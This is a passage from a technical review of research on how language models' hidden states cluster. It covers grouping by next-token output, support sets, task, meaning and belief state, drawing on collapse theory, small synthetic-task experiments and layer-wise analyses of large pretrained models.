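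NC4 is the most direct test of whether states group by output. The token with the nearest mean state matched the model's own prediction far more often than chance, so a state's position relative to the token groups carries much of the information about the prediction. But the states within a group are not uniform. In one of their largest models, Wu and Papyan examined 15 tokens with several senses, such as "light", "well" and "wave", and found that 13 had mean states closer to the overall center than the average token's. A plausible reason is that contexts for different senses have different states, which partly cancel in the average.

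### Collapse by the set of possible continuations

Complete NC1 would give each next-token class its own point, which is impossible when the same context is followed by different tokens. Over half of the TinyStories sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and about three quarters of those continue with a comma. The rest continue with other tokens, so this context belongs to several classes, and the model would have to put it in several places.

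Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, instead treat each distinct context j as a single item with a set of next-token frequencies. The tokens that ever follow it form its support S_j. In their model of training, a matrix W holds the unembedding vectors and a matrix H holds one final state h_j per context. Training minimizes

prediction loss(WH) + (λ/2)(‖W‖² + ‖H‖²)

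as the penalty λ on large vectors shrinks to zero.

The lowest possible prediction loss requires two things. Among tokens in the support, the difference between two logits must equal the log of the ratio of their frequencies, which is a finite number. Tokens outside the support need a probability of zero, which takes an infinite gap. As λ shrinks, the table of logits therefore splits into a fixed part that encodes frequencies and a growing part that depends only on which tokens are in each support. The growing part eventually determines the direction of the states:

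S_j = S_j′ ⇒ cos(h_j, h_j′) → 1

Zhao and colleagues call this subspace collapse, because the component that encodes the frequencies stays distinct.

The three-token vocabulary illustrates this. Suppose one context continues with "cold" 90% of the time and "harsh" 10%, another splits evenly between the two, and "small" never follows either. If the unembedding vectors are fixed and the states give "cold" and "harsh" the right ratio in each context, the cosine between the two states is 0.67 when "small" still has a probability of about 2%, and rises to 0.98 when that probability falls to roughly one in ten million. The Euclidean distance between the states stays at 1.55 throughout, so a study that used it would not detect the convergence.

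Grouping contexts by the set of tokens that can follow them differs from grouping them by their top token. If "Winter weather is" and "Desert conditions are" are both followed only by "cold" and "harsh", their states align even though their top tokens differ. The state for "The opposite of hot is", which is followed only by "cold", points in a different direction.

Partial overlap matters as well. In a symmetric case, where the data contain every possible support of k tokens from a vocabulary of V, the theory gives

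cos(h_j, h_j′) = (number of shared tokens − k²/V) / (k − k²/V)

With k = 3 and V = 100, contexts that share two continuations have a cosine of 0.66, those that share one have a cosine of 0.31, and those that share none have a cosine of −0.03. With k = 1, the formula gives −1/(V − 1) for contexts with different next tokens, which is the NC2 arrangement.

The degree to which contexts share continuations could explain how training on outputs alone leads a model to group contexts by meaning. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained a model on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". Contexts about animals formed one cluster and contexts about plants another, since attributes such as "grows roots" and "has green leaves" share many continuations. These broad categories emerged before narrower ones during training.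 *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) describes semantic geometry as transient. Meaning and continuations overlap so closely in such data that the clusters cannot show which of the two the model groups by.

### The assumptions and the small-scale tests

The theory of subspace collapse rests on several assumptions:

- The model can give each context any final state, as if the state were a free variable. A real network has to compute it from the tokens.
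- The hidden size is at least the vocabulary size.
- Training continues until the loss reaches its minimum, the entropy of the next tokens in the training data.
- Ordinary training ends up where the shrinking penalty does. For this kind of problem Zhao and colleagues treat that as a heuristic.

The condition on hidden size is nearly the opposite of the one in the algebra at the start. With at least as many dimensions as tokens, the centered unembedding vectors can't span the space, so different states can give the same prediction. The penalty on large vectors is what makes those states equal, because a component of the state that doesn't affect the prediction adds length without reducing the loss.

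In the main text experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with a hidden size of 128 and a vocabulary of 104 words. They used about 400 distinct five-word contexts from TinyStories and trained until the loss was within about 0.0001 of the minimum. They then measured the cosine similarity between the final-layer states from which the model predicts the sixth word. Contexts with the same support formed clear blocks of high similarity, in line with the pattern computed from the data alone. For example, "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" had closely aligned states.

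To get enough contexts with identical supports, the researchers replaced words in existing contexts with synonyms. Contexts in the same block therefore tend to share their meaning and many of their words as well as their continuations. As a partial control, the researchers also fitted the version with free vectors, which has no access to the words, and it produced the same blocks. So shared continuations are enough to create the pattern, but wording and meaning may have contributed to it in the transformer.

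A second experiment avoided the synonyms by training a 12-layer transformer on 100 unedited stories, which had a vocabulary of 128 tokens and around 100,000 distinct six-token contexts. Zhao and colleagues compared 100 contexts from ten supports, each with more than two tokens. Final states again aligned when contexts had the same support, and had low similarity when their supports had no token in common.

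Another experiment showed grouping by input tokens. An eight-layer transformer read 200 stories one character at a time, with contexts of 1 to 16 characters. The similarities between its final states roughly matched the supports. But contexts that ended in the same characters had strongly correlated states on average, even when their supports differed. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the network was too small to separate these contexts or training failed to separate them.

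Zhao and colleagues also disagree with Wu and Papyan about what lowers the loss. They read *Linguistic Collapse* as suggesting that tighter per-token classes lead to better predictions, and object that the training loss reaches its minimum when contexts with the same support collapse within a subspace. The example of "Once upon a time" shows that they are right about the minimum. But Wu and Papyan's evidence is a correlation between class tightness and loss on held-out text, in models that had not reached that minimum. Both results can hold, because contexts with an almost certain next token may move closer to that token's other contexts as a model improves. The classes would then tighten without causing the improvement.

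### What carries over to large models

Large models fail the condition on hidden size by a wide margin. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and a hidden size many times smaller. Zhao and colleagues tested a much milder case, with a vocabulary of 104 words and a final hidden size reduced to 64. The loss fell more slowly, but the similarities between contexts looked much the same. Zhao and Thrampoulidis still list models with a hidden size smaller than their vocabulary as needing a formal analysis.

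The other difficulty is that long contexts rarely repeat. A context that occurs once has a support of one token, so for such contexts subspace collapse is the same as per-token collapse. Taken literally, the theory then predicts the outcome its proponents argue against, but only for a model that has memorized the next token of every passage in its training data. Training of large models stops well before that point. Their predictions for new passages depend on how they generalize from similar ones, which a theory that allows each context to have any state can't describe.

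Zhao and Thrampoulidis examined GPT-2 using 500,000 contexts of 1 to 10 tokens and found interpretable groups among its unembedding vectors. However, building the table of supports for so much text would have taken too much computation, so they derived the groups from the model's vectors instead. They therefore showed that GPT-2's vectors have semantic structure, but did not test whether shared continuations predict it.

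Abrahao tested per-token collapse more directly, in 14 pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The models read Wikipedia articles, and Abrahao grouped the states at layer L − 1 (of L layers) by the token that came next, keeping only tokens that occurred at least 50 times. In 13 of the models, 79% to 91% of the variance was within groups of states followed by the same token, so the next token accounted for only about 9% to 21%. In GPT-2 XL, which Abrahao treats as a degenerate case, the within-group share was 69%. The within-group share showed no consistent trend with model size, and it stayed in the same range when Abrahao expanded the analysis from about 500 tokens to more than 24,000.

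These models are far from per-token collapse, and the figures show no sign that larger ones are approaching it. Abrahao gives a reason they can't reach it. Suppose "cold" and "harsh" belong to one category, and the context determines which one fits. If all contexts calling for that category had the same state, the model would give the two words the same odds in every one of them. The states must therefore spread out, and in the binary case Abrahao proves a minimum spread that grows with how much the context reveals about the choice.

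The measurements agree with part of this account. In every model and set of categories tested, the mean states of tokens in the same category lay further apart when the choice between them depended more on context. Total variance showed no such relationship, so the result doesn't show that all the variation among states with the same next token helps with prediction.

The figures also don't rule out grouping by predicted distribution. Abrahao sorted states by the token that actually followed, which often can't be predicted from the context. "Winter weather is" could continue with "cold" in one article and "harsh" in another, but the model's prediction is the same both times. Two contexts followed by "cold" may also have very different next-token distributions. To test the stronger form of output grouping, researchers would have to compare the states with the model's full predictions at layers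 early enough that the algebra doesn't guarantee the answer.

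## Small models trained on artificial tasks

Researchers who create the training data know the true next-token distribution for every context and can vary wording, meaning, task and output independently. They have used this to separate wording from task, meaning from output, and the next token from later tokens.

### Similar instructions for different tasks

Wu and Varshney (2024), in *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering*, trained a six-layer transformer with a hidden size of 768 on 50 invented tasks. Each task is a list of five input–output pairs, such as K → T, with symbols drawn from a set of 25. Each prompt contains an instruction and then an input, and the model has to predict the output. The instructions are meaningless strings from another set of 35 symbols, generated from regular expressions. A regular expression is a pattern that describes a family of strings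 ("ab*", for instance, covers "a", "ab", "abb" and so on). Each task has between one and six of these patterns, which stand in for different ways of phrasing the same request.

Many tasks share inputs, so the input symbol alone doesn't reveal the task. Wu and Varshney also built hard examples by changing one word in some training instructions and assigning each altered instruction to a new task with the same inputs but different outputs. Similarly, changing "initial" to "secondary" in "return the initial letter" changes the right answer. If hidden states group by wording, a hard example's hidden state should be close to that of its original.

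The researchers ran k-means on the last-token states (here, the states at the input symbol) in every layer throughout training. The clusters' agreement with the task labels hardly changed in the embedding layer. In the other layers it rose during training, and it tended to be greater in higher layers. Late in training, the F1 score exceeded 0.9 on a sample of the training data that included both the hard examples and their originals. The states also clustered by task for instructions absent from the training data, and in models with hidden sizes of 32 and 2,048.

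Accuracy stayed near zero for the first few epochs (passes through the training data), although the loss was already falling. Wu and Varshney suggest that the model learned to identify the tasks before it learned to solve them, but they didn't test this with an intervention.

For each unseen instruction, they also looked up the nearest states from the training data. The share of these neighbors with the same task rose sharply during training, and so did the accuracy of predicting the output from the neighbors alone. The rise in accuracy implies that the nearest states tend to share the output as well as the task. Prompts for the same task usually have different outputs because their inputs differ, so neighbors that shared only the task would often give the wrong answer. K-means with finer labels is consistent with this, since the states also clustered by the regular expression behind the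 instruction, and by the combination of expression and input–output pair.

The hard examples show that wording alone doesn't explain the grouping, but they can't show whether the states group by task or by output, because a hard example differs from its original in both. The overall task score is better evidence on that question, because a task's five pairs would mostly fall into different clusters if the states grouped only by output. However, Wu and Varshney didn't score output as a separate label. They also applied t-SNE before k-means whenever it improved the clustering, so the scores may overstate how well the original states separate. The training data also included the hard examples, so the model could have memorized them.

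Another of their experiments shows that the task is easy to read from the final layer. To change the model's outputs on a few tasks without affecting the others, the researchers trained a linear classifier to recognize those few tasks from the last-token state, using only one example of each of the other tasks. They then gave the recognized prompts a separate output layer. Accuracy on the other tasks fell by 8.7 percentage points, compared with 21 points when they fine-tuned the whole model.

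### The follow-up on open models

Wu and Varshney then tested five pretrained models on 16 natural-language tasks, such as finding antonyms, translating English to French, and naming a country's capital. They used ChatGPT to write 50 versions of each task description and combined these with ten single-word input–output pairs per task.

For the task score, however, they gave all tasks in the same category the same label, which left only three "tasks" (translation, linguistic and knowledge). They also scored the instruction's source, which is the description that ChatGPT reworded to produce the instruction. Each of the 16 tasks has one description, so this label is what most people would call the task. The table gives F1 followed by the adjusted Rand index (ARI).

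| Model | Category (3 labels) | Instruction source (16 labels) | Source and word pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.959 / 0.872 | 0.571 / 0.438 | 0.940 / 0.903 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.953 / 0.855 | 0.546 / 0.381 | 0.936 / 0.893 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Instruct | 0.917 / 0.756 | 0.563 / 0.339 | 0.932 / 0.890 |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.887 / 0.697 | 0.652 / 0.485 | 0.465 / 0.345 |
| Instruct-GPT-J-6B | 0.907 / 0.749 | 0.471 / 0.290 | 0.170 / 0.084 |

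LLaMA-7B's score of 0.959 means that its states separate translation from, say, grammar exercises. Only the much weaker score of 0.571 bears on whether antonym prompts form a group apart from plural prompts.

The categories also differ in their instructions and inputs, not only in the operation. Translation instructions all ask for a translation, and the inputs to the knowledge tasks are names of places and people. A baseline from the embedding layer or from word overlap would show how much these differences explain the grouping, but Wu and Varshney report only the layer with the best F1 for the category label. That choice favors the category over the other two labels and leaves out how the grouping changes with depth.

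In the three LLaMA models, the finest label has the highest ARI. Prompts with the same source and word pair have the same task and output, but they also end in the same input word, so grouping by the final token could account for some of that score. The GPT-J models don't show this pattern. These results are compatible with grouping by task, but they are much weaker evidence for it than the experiment with invented instructions.

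### Shared meaning without shared outputs

Under the theory of subspace collapse, states align when their contexts share continuations. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis gave each context exactly one output, so contexts with different outputs shared no continuation, even when their meanings were related. In this setting, neural collapse predicts that states with different outputs end up equally far apart, whatever the contexts mean.

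Each input in their simplest language consists of an ID number, a color and a shape. For example, "768 DARK_RED SMALL_CIRCLE" has the output RED_CIRCLE. Two colors and four shapes make eight outputs, and there are 800 inputs, each with its own ID. Every color and shape has three variants. To the model these are arbitrary tokens, so it has to learn from the outputs that DARK_RED and LIGHT_RED belong together. The two hypotheses predict different tables of similarities:

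| Pair of inputs | Grouping by meaning | Grouping by output |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle and another red circle | 2 | 1 |
| Red circle and red square | 1 | 0 |
| Red circle and blue star | 0 | 0 |

The researchers used RSA to compare both tables with the dot products between final-layer states, in models with 1 to 8 layers and hidden sizes from 4 to 64. The correlation with the meaning table peaked close to 1 in some models. In the largest model, the states at epoch 30 followed this table, with red circles closer to red squares than to blue stars. By epoch 10,000 these differences had weakened, and the states had moved toward the arrangement that depends only on the output. Larger models showed both phases more strongly, so a shortage of dimensions doesn't explain the early grouping by meaning.

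With eight equally common outputs, the two tables have a correlation of 5/7, or about 0.71, so states grouped purely by output would still appear to match meaning fairly well. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without pairs that had the same output. They also checked whether pairs with different outputs were more similar when they shared a color or shape. Both measures rose early in training and fell later, which confirms that the early phase involves more than grouping by output.

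Shared tokens can't fully explain the early phase either. If the variants are equally common, a table that counts shared color and shape tokens correlates with the meaning table at only about 0.48.

The model still learned these meanings from outputs. DARK_RED and LIGHT_RED both precede all four red outputs, although no single context has more than one output. A simplified model, which adds up a vector for each feature of the input and scales the sum to length 1, shows how this can lead to grouping by meaning. When training adjusts the vector for "red" because of one example, it moves every other red example too. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions on the starting point, the first training step changes the states by approximately

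constant × W(I + m BᵀB)

where W holds the output vectors, I is the identity matrix, m is the number of inputs per output, and BᵀB is the table of shared attributes (2, 1 or 0) for each pair of outputs. Later in training, the unique IDs allow each example to move independently, and the lowest possible loss requires the label-only arrangement. If the researchers leave out the scaling to length 1, the simplified model keeps its grouping by meaning to the end.

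The other two languages are more like sentences. In one, the output is an object whose class depends on the classes of the subject and the verb, and some verb classes are much more common than others. In the other, the word that determines the output has no fixed position, so the model has to use the nesting of brackets to find it. In both languages, models first grouped inputs by meaning and later shifted toward grouping them by output. The shift was least complete with nested brackets, where traces of the meaning groups remained at epoch 10,000, especially in narrow models.

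The rules of the nested language determine the category of the output but not the exact token. A model can therefore get the exact token right only by memorizing the training examples, which suggests that the later phase in this language comes from repetition. For new strings, every context with the same category has the same best prediction, so grouping by meaning and grouping by predicted distribution would give the same groups.

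The results also depend on the layer. In the color–shape language, early and middle layers sometimes still grouped inputs by meaning after the final layer had shifted toward grouping by output. In the other two languages, the upper layers often showed strong signs of both, so grouping by meaning is not limited to the earlier layers.

### The same next token but a different future

The models in these experiments only had to predict one output token. In real text, two contexts can have the same next-token distribution but differ in what follows later. For example, a model might begin its answers to two unrelated questions with "The".

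Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied such cases with hidden Markov models. These are simple generators that move between a few hidden states with fixed probabilities and emit a token at each step. An observer who knows the probabilities but sees only the tokens can work out how likely each hidden state is. This set of probabilities is called the belief state. If η is the current belief and the matrix T(x) gives the probabilities of emitting token x while moving from one hidden state to another, the belief after seeing x is

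η′ = η T(x) / (sum of the entries of η T(x))

One of their examples is a generator that repeats a cycle of three tokens: a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle would make these predictions:

| Tokens seen | Belief that the cycle is at 0 / 1 / random | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
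| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 50% | 100% |

All three contexts have the same next-token distribution, so a model would give them the same state if it grouped by immediate output, but different states if it grouped by belief.

Next-token training indirectly rewards a model for representing the distinction, because the distinction affects predictions at later positions. A recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and passes on a single state, has to store the distinction to predict optimally. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that this need is much less obvious for a transformer, which can look back at earlier tokens.

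Researchers trained transformers on data from two generators and fitted a linear map from the transformers' hidden states, at all token positions, to the correct beliefs. One generator, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. Its possible beliefs form a fractal, which the map recovered from the 64-dimensional states of the final layer. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the contexts, the map no longer recovered the fractal. However, each next-token distribution in Mess3 corresponds to just one belief, so this experiment can't distinguish grouping by belief from grouping by immediate output.

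The other generator, RRXOR, can help distinguish grouping by belief from grouping by next-token prediction. It emits two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Both random bits are coin flips to the observer, but before the second one, the observer must also remember the first to predict the third. RRXOR has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same next-token distribution. After the linear map, distances between the transformer's states matched distances between correct beliefs closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-token distributions much less closely (R² = 0.31). Because the researchers had fitted the map to the beliefs, these figures show that the beliefs can be read from the states, not that they account for most of the distance between the states.

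The full pattern for RRXOR appeared only when the researchers joined the states from all layers into one vector. Shai and colleagues point out that the final layer can discard distinctions that don't affect the next token. Under the conditions described earlier, equal predictions imply equal final states.

A transformer can thus group contexts by immediate output in its final layer while the layers together still encode differences in later output. Researchers who label prompts only by their next token would treat two prompts that lead to the same first word but different answers as having the same output. They could then wrongly attribute the distance between the prompts' internal states to meaning or task. Prompts with the same meaning also usually share their whole continuation, so apparent grouping by meaning may be grouping by a longer stretch of output.

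Grouping can change within a layer. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) examined a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3. Its states matched the belief pattern after the MLP, but formed a different fractal between attention and the MLP. Attention adds a separate correction for each earlier token, and the weights shrink by a constant factor per step back (0.55 in one model). In correct updating, by contrast, a token's effect depends on the tokens before it.

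States can also encode several beliefs at once. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent generators and used a single token for each combination of their outputs. Nothing in the data marked the tokens as combinations of five outputs. After training, about ten dimensions held 95% of the variance in the model's states, whereas a joint belief about all five generators would vary in 242. The beliefs about each generator lay in a separate subspace at right angles to the others. Two contexts can therefore be close in one subspace and far apart in another, which no single set of clusters can express. As with Mess3, the belief about each generator corresponds one to one with the prediction of its next output, so this experiment doesn't separate beliefs from immediate outputs.

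### How far the results carry over to language models

Because researchers control the training data, experiments on small models can show that next-token training is enough to produce a certain grouping, and that the grouping doesn't require another cause, such as shared wording. But they can't establish how much each property contributes to the distances in a large model, because that depends on the model's data and length of training. For example, the output-only phase in *Structure Before Collapse* came after thousands of passes through the same data. Large language models usually see a text far fewer times, and the paper leaves open whether the same sequence of phases occurs with fresh data.

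The tasks are also artificial because Wu and Varshney's model saw every input–output pair during training, and each task was a short list to memorize. A language model that finds antonyms has to apply the operation to new words, and may represent that kind of task differently.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) raises a similar objection to the belief-state experiments. A hidden Markov model generates the entire language in those experiments, but natural text depends on many hidden variables at once. Shai and colleagues themselves expect that a full belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a model could only store a compressed version.

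The correct beliefs for natural text are also unknown, so researchers can instead look for the shape that beliefs would form, a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions, with one corner for each hidden state. But *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a group of features can form such a shape by covering different parts of one variable, without encoding how likely each hidden state is.

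In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) also used artificial data but tested pretrained models. They gave six open language models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. They had chosen hidden Markov models whose output the language models could learn to predict well from the prompt alone. Linear probes on the last 5,000 positions recovered the beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, and the layer with the peak ranged from early to late.

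These scores partly reflect how easy the beliefs are to fit. In most families of generators, probes did surprisingly well even on sequences in which each letter depended only on the one before, or on none. A fairer baseline is the accuracy of predicting beliefs from the true next-token probabilities. The hidden states beat this baseline in two of the four families, so they contained information about the future beyond the next token. The result was mixed in the third family, and the comparison is impossible in the fourth, Mess3.

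Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief component of the states at the last ten positions with the component for a different belief. Doing this in the final third of the layers shifted the model's next-token predictions toward those implied by the new belief, while inserting a random belief did not. However, a belief includes the next-token distribution, which alone could have caused the shift. When the researchers changed beliefs without changing that distribution, probes could detect the change in later layers. It is still unknown whether the change affects the model's predictions at later positions.

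## What groups together in large trained models, layer by layer

Researchers can choose a large language model's prompts and record its hidden states at every layer, even though they can't retrain the model for every hypothesis. If they label each prompt in several ways, they can check which label best explains which hidden states are close together at each layer.

### From layout to action in grid puzzles

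The most detailed comparison of this kind uses the 1,600 grid puzzles that Mondorf and colleagues generated. A short program defines each puzzle by combining a layout, a selector for the objects to change and an action. Each puzzle also illustrates one of 16 concepts, and the concept limits which components can go together. An action like recoloring occurs with many layouts and concepts, so two recoloring puzzles may have little else in common.

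Each prompt contained three examples of a puzzle, each with an input grid and the correct output grid. The researchers recorded the models' hidden state at the closing bracket of the third output grid. They did this with eight different sets of examples per puzzle, averaged the eight states, and subtracted the mean over all puzzles. Averaging suppresses details that differ between example sets, so the results reflect properties of the whole puzzle more than the contents of any one prompt.

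Every prompt has a closing bracket at this position, so the current token can't distinguish the puzzles. The grid to be transformed comes later in the prompt, so the state can't contain the answer, and shared answers can't explain any grouping by action here.

In the early layers of Qwen3.5-27B, the states group mainly by layout. Separation by layout then declines, while separation by action rises from 61.6% to a peak of 73.4% at layer 39. At that layer, the separation probability is 64.5% for concept, 62.5% for layout and 57.7% for selector. Action remains the strongest label through the final layer, at 70.5%, although layout partly recovers. Three other models also shift from layout to action:

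| Model | Separation by action, layer 0 | Peak | Test grids solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 61.6% | 73.4% (layer 39) | 63.5% |
| Gemma4-31B | 62.4% | 68.4% (layer 34) | 58.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.9% | 67.9% (layer 20) | 45.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.5% | 69.7% (layer 30) | 32.9% |

These are tendencies rather than tight clusters. Even at the peak, a puzzle with a different action is the closer one in more than a quarter of comparisons. Stronger grouping by action also doesn't go with better performance across models, since Qwen3.5-9B has a higher peak than Gemma4-31B but solves far fewer grids. (The models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the recorded states come from before that reasoning.)

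The low score for selectors doesn't mean that the models ignore them. The selector matters as much to the answer as the action does, because a model that recolors the wrong objects gets the puzzle wrong. A property can be essential to the output and still account for little of the distance between states, as in the small networks of Lampinen and colleagues.

Action and concept labels overlap for some puzzles. The concept "copy", for example, nearly determines the action. For concepts like this, the two labels give almost the same scores. Separation by action peaks at only 66.2%, and by the final layer of Qwen3.5-27B all four labels are at about 60%. Separation by action is strongest where the concept label can't account for it, as with "inside and outside", which can go with many actions. For such concepts, it reaches about 76% and is still 74.2% in the final layer.

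### Do the puzzles just look alike?

Puzzles with the same action may also look alike. If recoloring puzzles tended to have large grids, for example, states that grouped by grid size would appear to group by action. To test for this, Mondorf and colleagues compared each puzzle's distance to a puzzle with the same action and to one with a different action, but only when those two comparison puzzles had the same type of layout and looked similar.

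Visual similarity was measured using 30 features of each pair of input and output grids, including the size and shape of both grids, the proportion of each color, and how many cells changed. The strictest version of the test kept only the most similar quarter of puzzle pairs, which reduced the peak in Qwen3.5-27B from 73.4% to 71.6%. The reduction was much larger in early and late layers, so part of the apparent grouping by action there was grouping by appearance.

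The researchers also ran the same comparisons using 132 visual features per puzzle instead of hidden states, including the number, size and position of objects. Separation by action was 59.96%, compared with 71.6% for the model. The matching had already removed most of the visual differences, so a low figure was expected, but it shows that the remaining differences in these features can't explain the model's score.

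Matching can't fully separate action from appearance, because the examples show each action's effect. If the action moves an object, the object is in a different place in the output grid. The features don't record which cells changed or where a particular object went, so a model could group puzzles by these visible patterns without representing the action more abstractly. The result is also correlational.

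Grouping by action was even stronger in VARC, an 18-million-parameter network trained from scratch on the puzzles. VARC learns one vector per puzzle and uses it for every grid in that puzzle, so the vector has to encode the rule. Separation probability for these vectors was 86.2% for action, 70.8% for concept and 57.1% for layout, and strict visual matching left the action score almost unchanged. VARC isn't a language model and is trained without words such as "recolor", so learning to predict output grids is enough to produce grouping by action.

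### Subjects and answer letters in multiple-choice questions

Earlier evidence on how grouping changes with depth came from multiple-choice questions. *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of preparing a model for MMLU, a benchmark with 57 subjects in which the model picks one of four options by its letter. Few-shot prompting puts some solved examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning trains the model further on solved examples, and the prompt then contains only the question.

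The researchers recorded last-token states for 9,181 questions in models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. Their clustering method finds density peaks, places where states are more crowded than in the space around them. It estimates the crowding around each state from the distance to its 16th nearest neighbor, and merges two peaks if the space between them is nearly as crowded as the peaks. Unlike k-means, this method doesn't require the number of clusters in advance and can find clusters of irregular shape.

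The table gives the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between the clusters and two sets of labels. The subject scores are peaks in early layers, and the letter scores are typical values in the second half of the network.

| Model | Subject, no examples | Subject, 5 examples | Letter, 5 examples | Letter, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | about 0.25 | 0.82 | under 0.05 | about 0.25 |
| Llama3-70B | about 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.35–0.40 | about 0.45 |
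| Mistral-7B | under 0.18 | 0.63 | under 0.05 | about 0.2 |

With five examples, the clusters matched subjects best at layer 4 in Llama3-8B, layer 5 in Mistral-7B and layer 7 in Llama3-70B. In 75 of the 77 clusters at layer 4 of Llama3-8B, more than 80% of the questions came from one subject. Clusters for related subjects, such as physics and chemistry or statistics and machine learning, were also near each other.

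Shared wording could explain much of this. The pool of examples had only five per subject. If each question came with examples from its own subject, as is usual for MMLU, then all five-example prompts on a subject contained the same five examples, in varying order. States that grouped by tokens would then group by subject too. The rise in ARI with each added example and the peak within the first few layers both fit this explanation. Using examples from unrelated subjects would be a better test. The scores without examples avoid this problem, so they are the fairer measure of grouping by topic, although questions on the same subject still share vocabulary.

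The pattern changes abruptly near the middle of the network. With examples in the prompt, Llama3-8B has 60 to 70 clusters in its first half, but only 10 to 20 after layer 16. The intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which nearby states vary, peaks at about the same depth. After this point, the fine-tuned models develop four or five large clusters, most of them dominated by a single answer letter.

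The ARI for letters understates this grouping. Doimo and colleagues compared the clusters with the correct answers, so a model's mistakes lower the score even if its states group perfectly by the letter it chooses. Suppose the four letters are equally common and the mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong letters. For a model with accuracy p, clusters that perfectly matched its own choices would then score

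ARI = ((4p − 1) / 3)²

The fine-tuned models had accuracies of 65% (Llama3-8B), 78.5% (Llama3-70B) and 62% (Mistral-7B). If their late states grouped entirely by the chosen letter, these accuracies would give scores of 0.28, 0.51 and 0.24. The measured scores are close, at about 0.25, 0.45 and 0.2, so the late states may group almost completely by the chosen letter.

Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B had similar accuracy with few-shot prompting and fine-tuning, so mistakes can't explain why their letter scores are so low with few-shot prompting. Doimo and colleagues point out that the final layer can separate the letters even if the states don't form clusters. When a model's prediction is uncertain, many states lie close to the boundary between two letters. They only need to be on the correct side of it, and there may be no gap between the states on either side.

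### What kind of label is an answer letter?

Every MMLU prompt involves the same operation, choosing an option, so the answer letters aren't different tasks in the sense used here, and the benchmark can't show whether states group by task. The letter also doesn't reflect the meaning of the question, because "B" is the right answer to questions in every subject, and reordering the options can change the letter without changing the question.

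Shared input tokens can't explain the clusters, since every prompt lists all four letters. "Output" is the best description, because the answer letter is the next token and also the entire answer. However, "B" always labels the second option, so a state may encode "second option", which the model only later converts to "B". Labeling the options P, Q, R and S in half the prompts would show whether states group by position or by letter.

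Fine-tuning for this test also resembles the setting of neural collapse more than ordinary next-token prediction does, because there are only four possible outputs, they are about equally common, and the model has thousands of dimensions to separate them. Strong grouping by letter after such training is therefore weak evidence that language models generally group by output. The depth of the grouping is more informative. In Llama3-8B, the letter clusters hold most of the data from about layer 20 of 32, well before the final layer, where equal predictions force states together.

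### Clustering ordinary text without labels

Most text has no correct answer or obvious task, but researchers can still cluster the states at ordinary token positions and inspect what the members of each cluster have in common.

When k-means sorts about 25 million token states from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into 64 clusters, many clusters match kinds of words, such as verbs, adjectives, place names and drug codes. The states come from 50,000 documents of mixed text and are centered and scaled to length 1 before clustering. Splitting the clusters into 2,048 can separate different uses of a word. For example, "in" has separate clusters for when it follows a verb, appears in medical text or starts a sentence. But some splits have no clear meaning. When the verb cluster splits, "is", "was" and "are" end up on both sides.

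A language model judge, given 20 snippets from one of these clusters and 20 from assorted other clusters, picks out the single-cluster set about 97% of the time. However, the snippets from the single cluster are the 20 closest to its center, out of roughly 160,000 candidates at the coarsest level, so this result is only weak evidence about typical members.

A cluster of similar tokens can also be a cluster of similar outputs, since the current word limits what can follow. One test took a prompt ending in "import java" and replaced the state at its last token with the center of a cluster for "org". The model continued as if that token had been "org". The clusters alone can't show whether similar tokens or similar outputs brought the states together.

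Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, tried to distinguish grouping by input from grouping by output at every layer. They took the model's states at 100,000 token positions in Wikipedia sentences, scaled them to length 1 and reduced them to 50 dimensions with UMAP. They then clustered them with HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions and leaves sparse points out as noise. Another language model labeled each cluster from its most common tokens, a few contexts and the tokens the studied model most often predicted next.

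| Label | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clusters, all layers | 9,398 | 11,496 |
| Type: meaning | 45.7% | 39.8% |
| Type: grammar or form | 45.1% | 53.2% |
| Type: mixed | 9.1% | 7.0% |
| Evidence: input | 93.4% | 96.3% |
| Evidence: input and output | 6.6% | 3.7% |
| Evidence: output only | 0% | 0% |

The share of clusters based on grammar or word form stayed fairly constant through the first half of Llama's layers and the first two thirds of Qwen's, then fell as clusters that mixed grammar and meaning became more common. The share of clusters with evidence from both input and output also rose toward the last layers, but no cluster in either model was labeled output-only.

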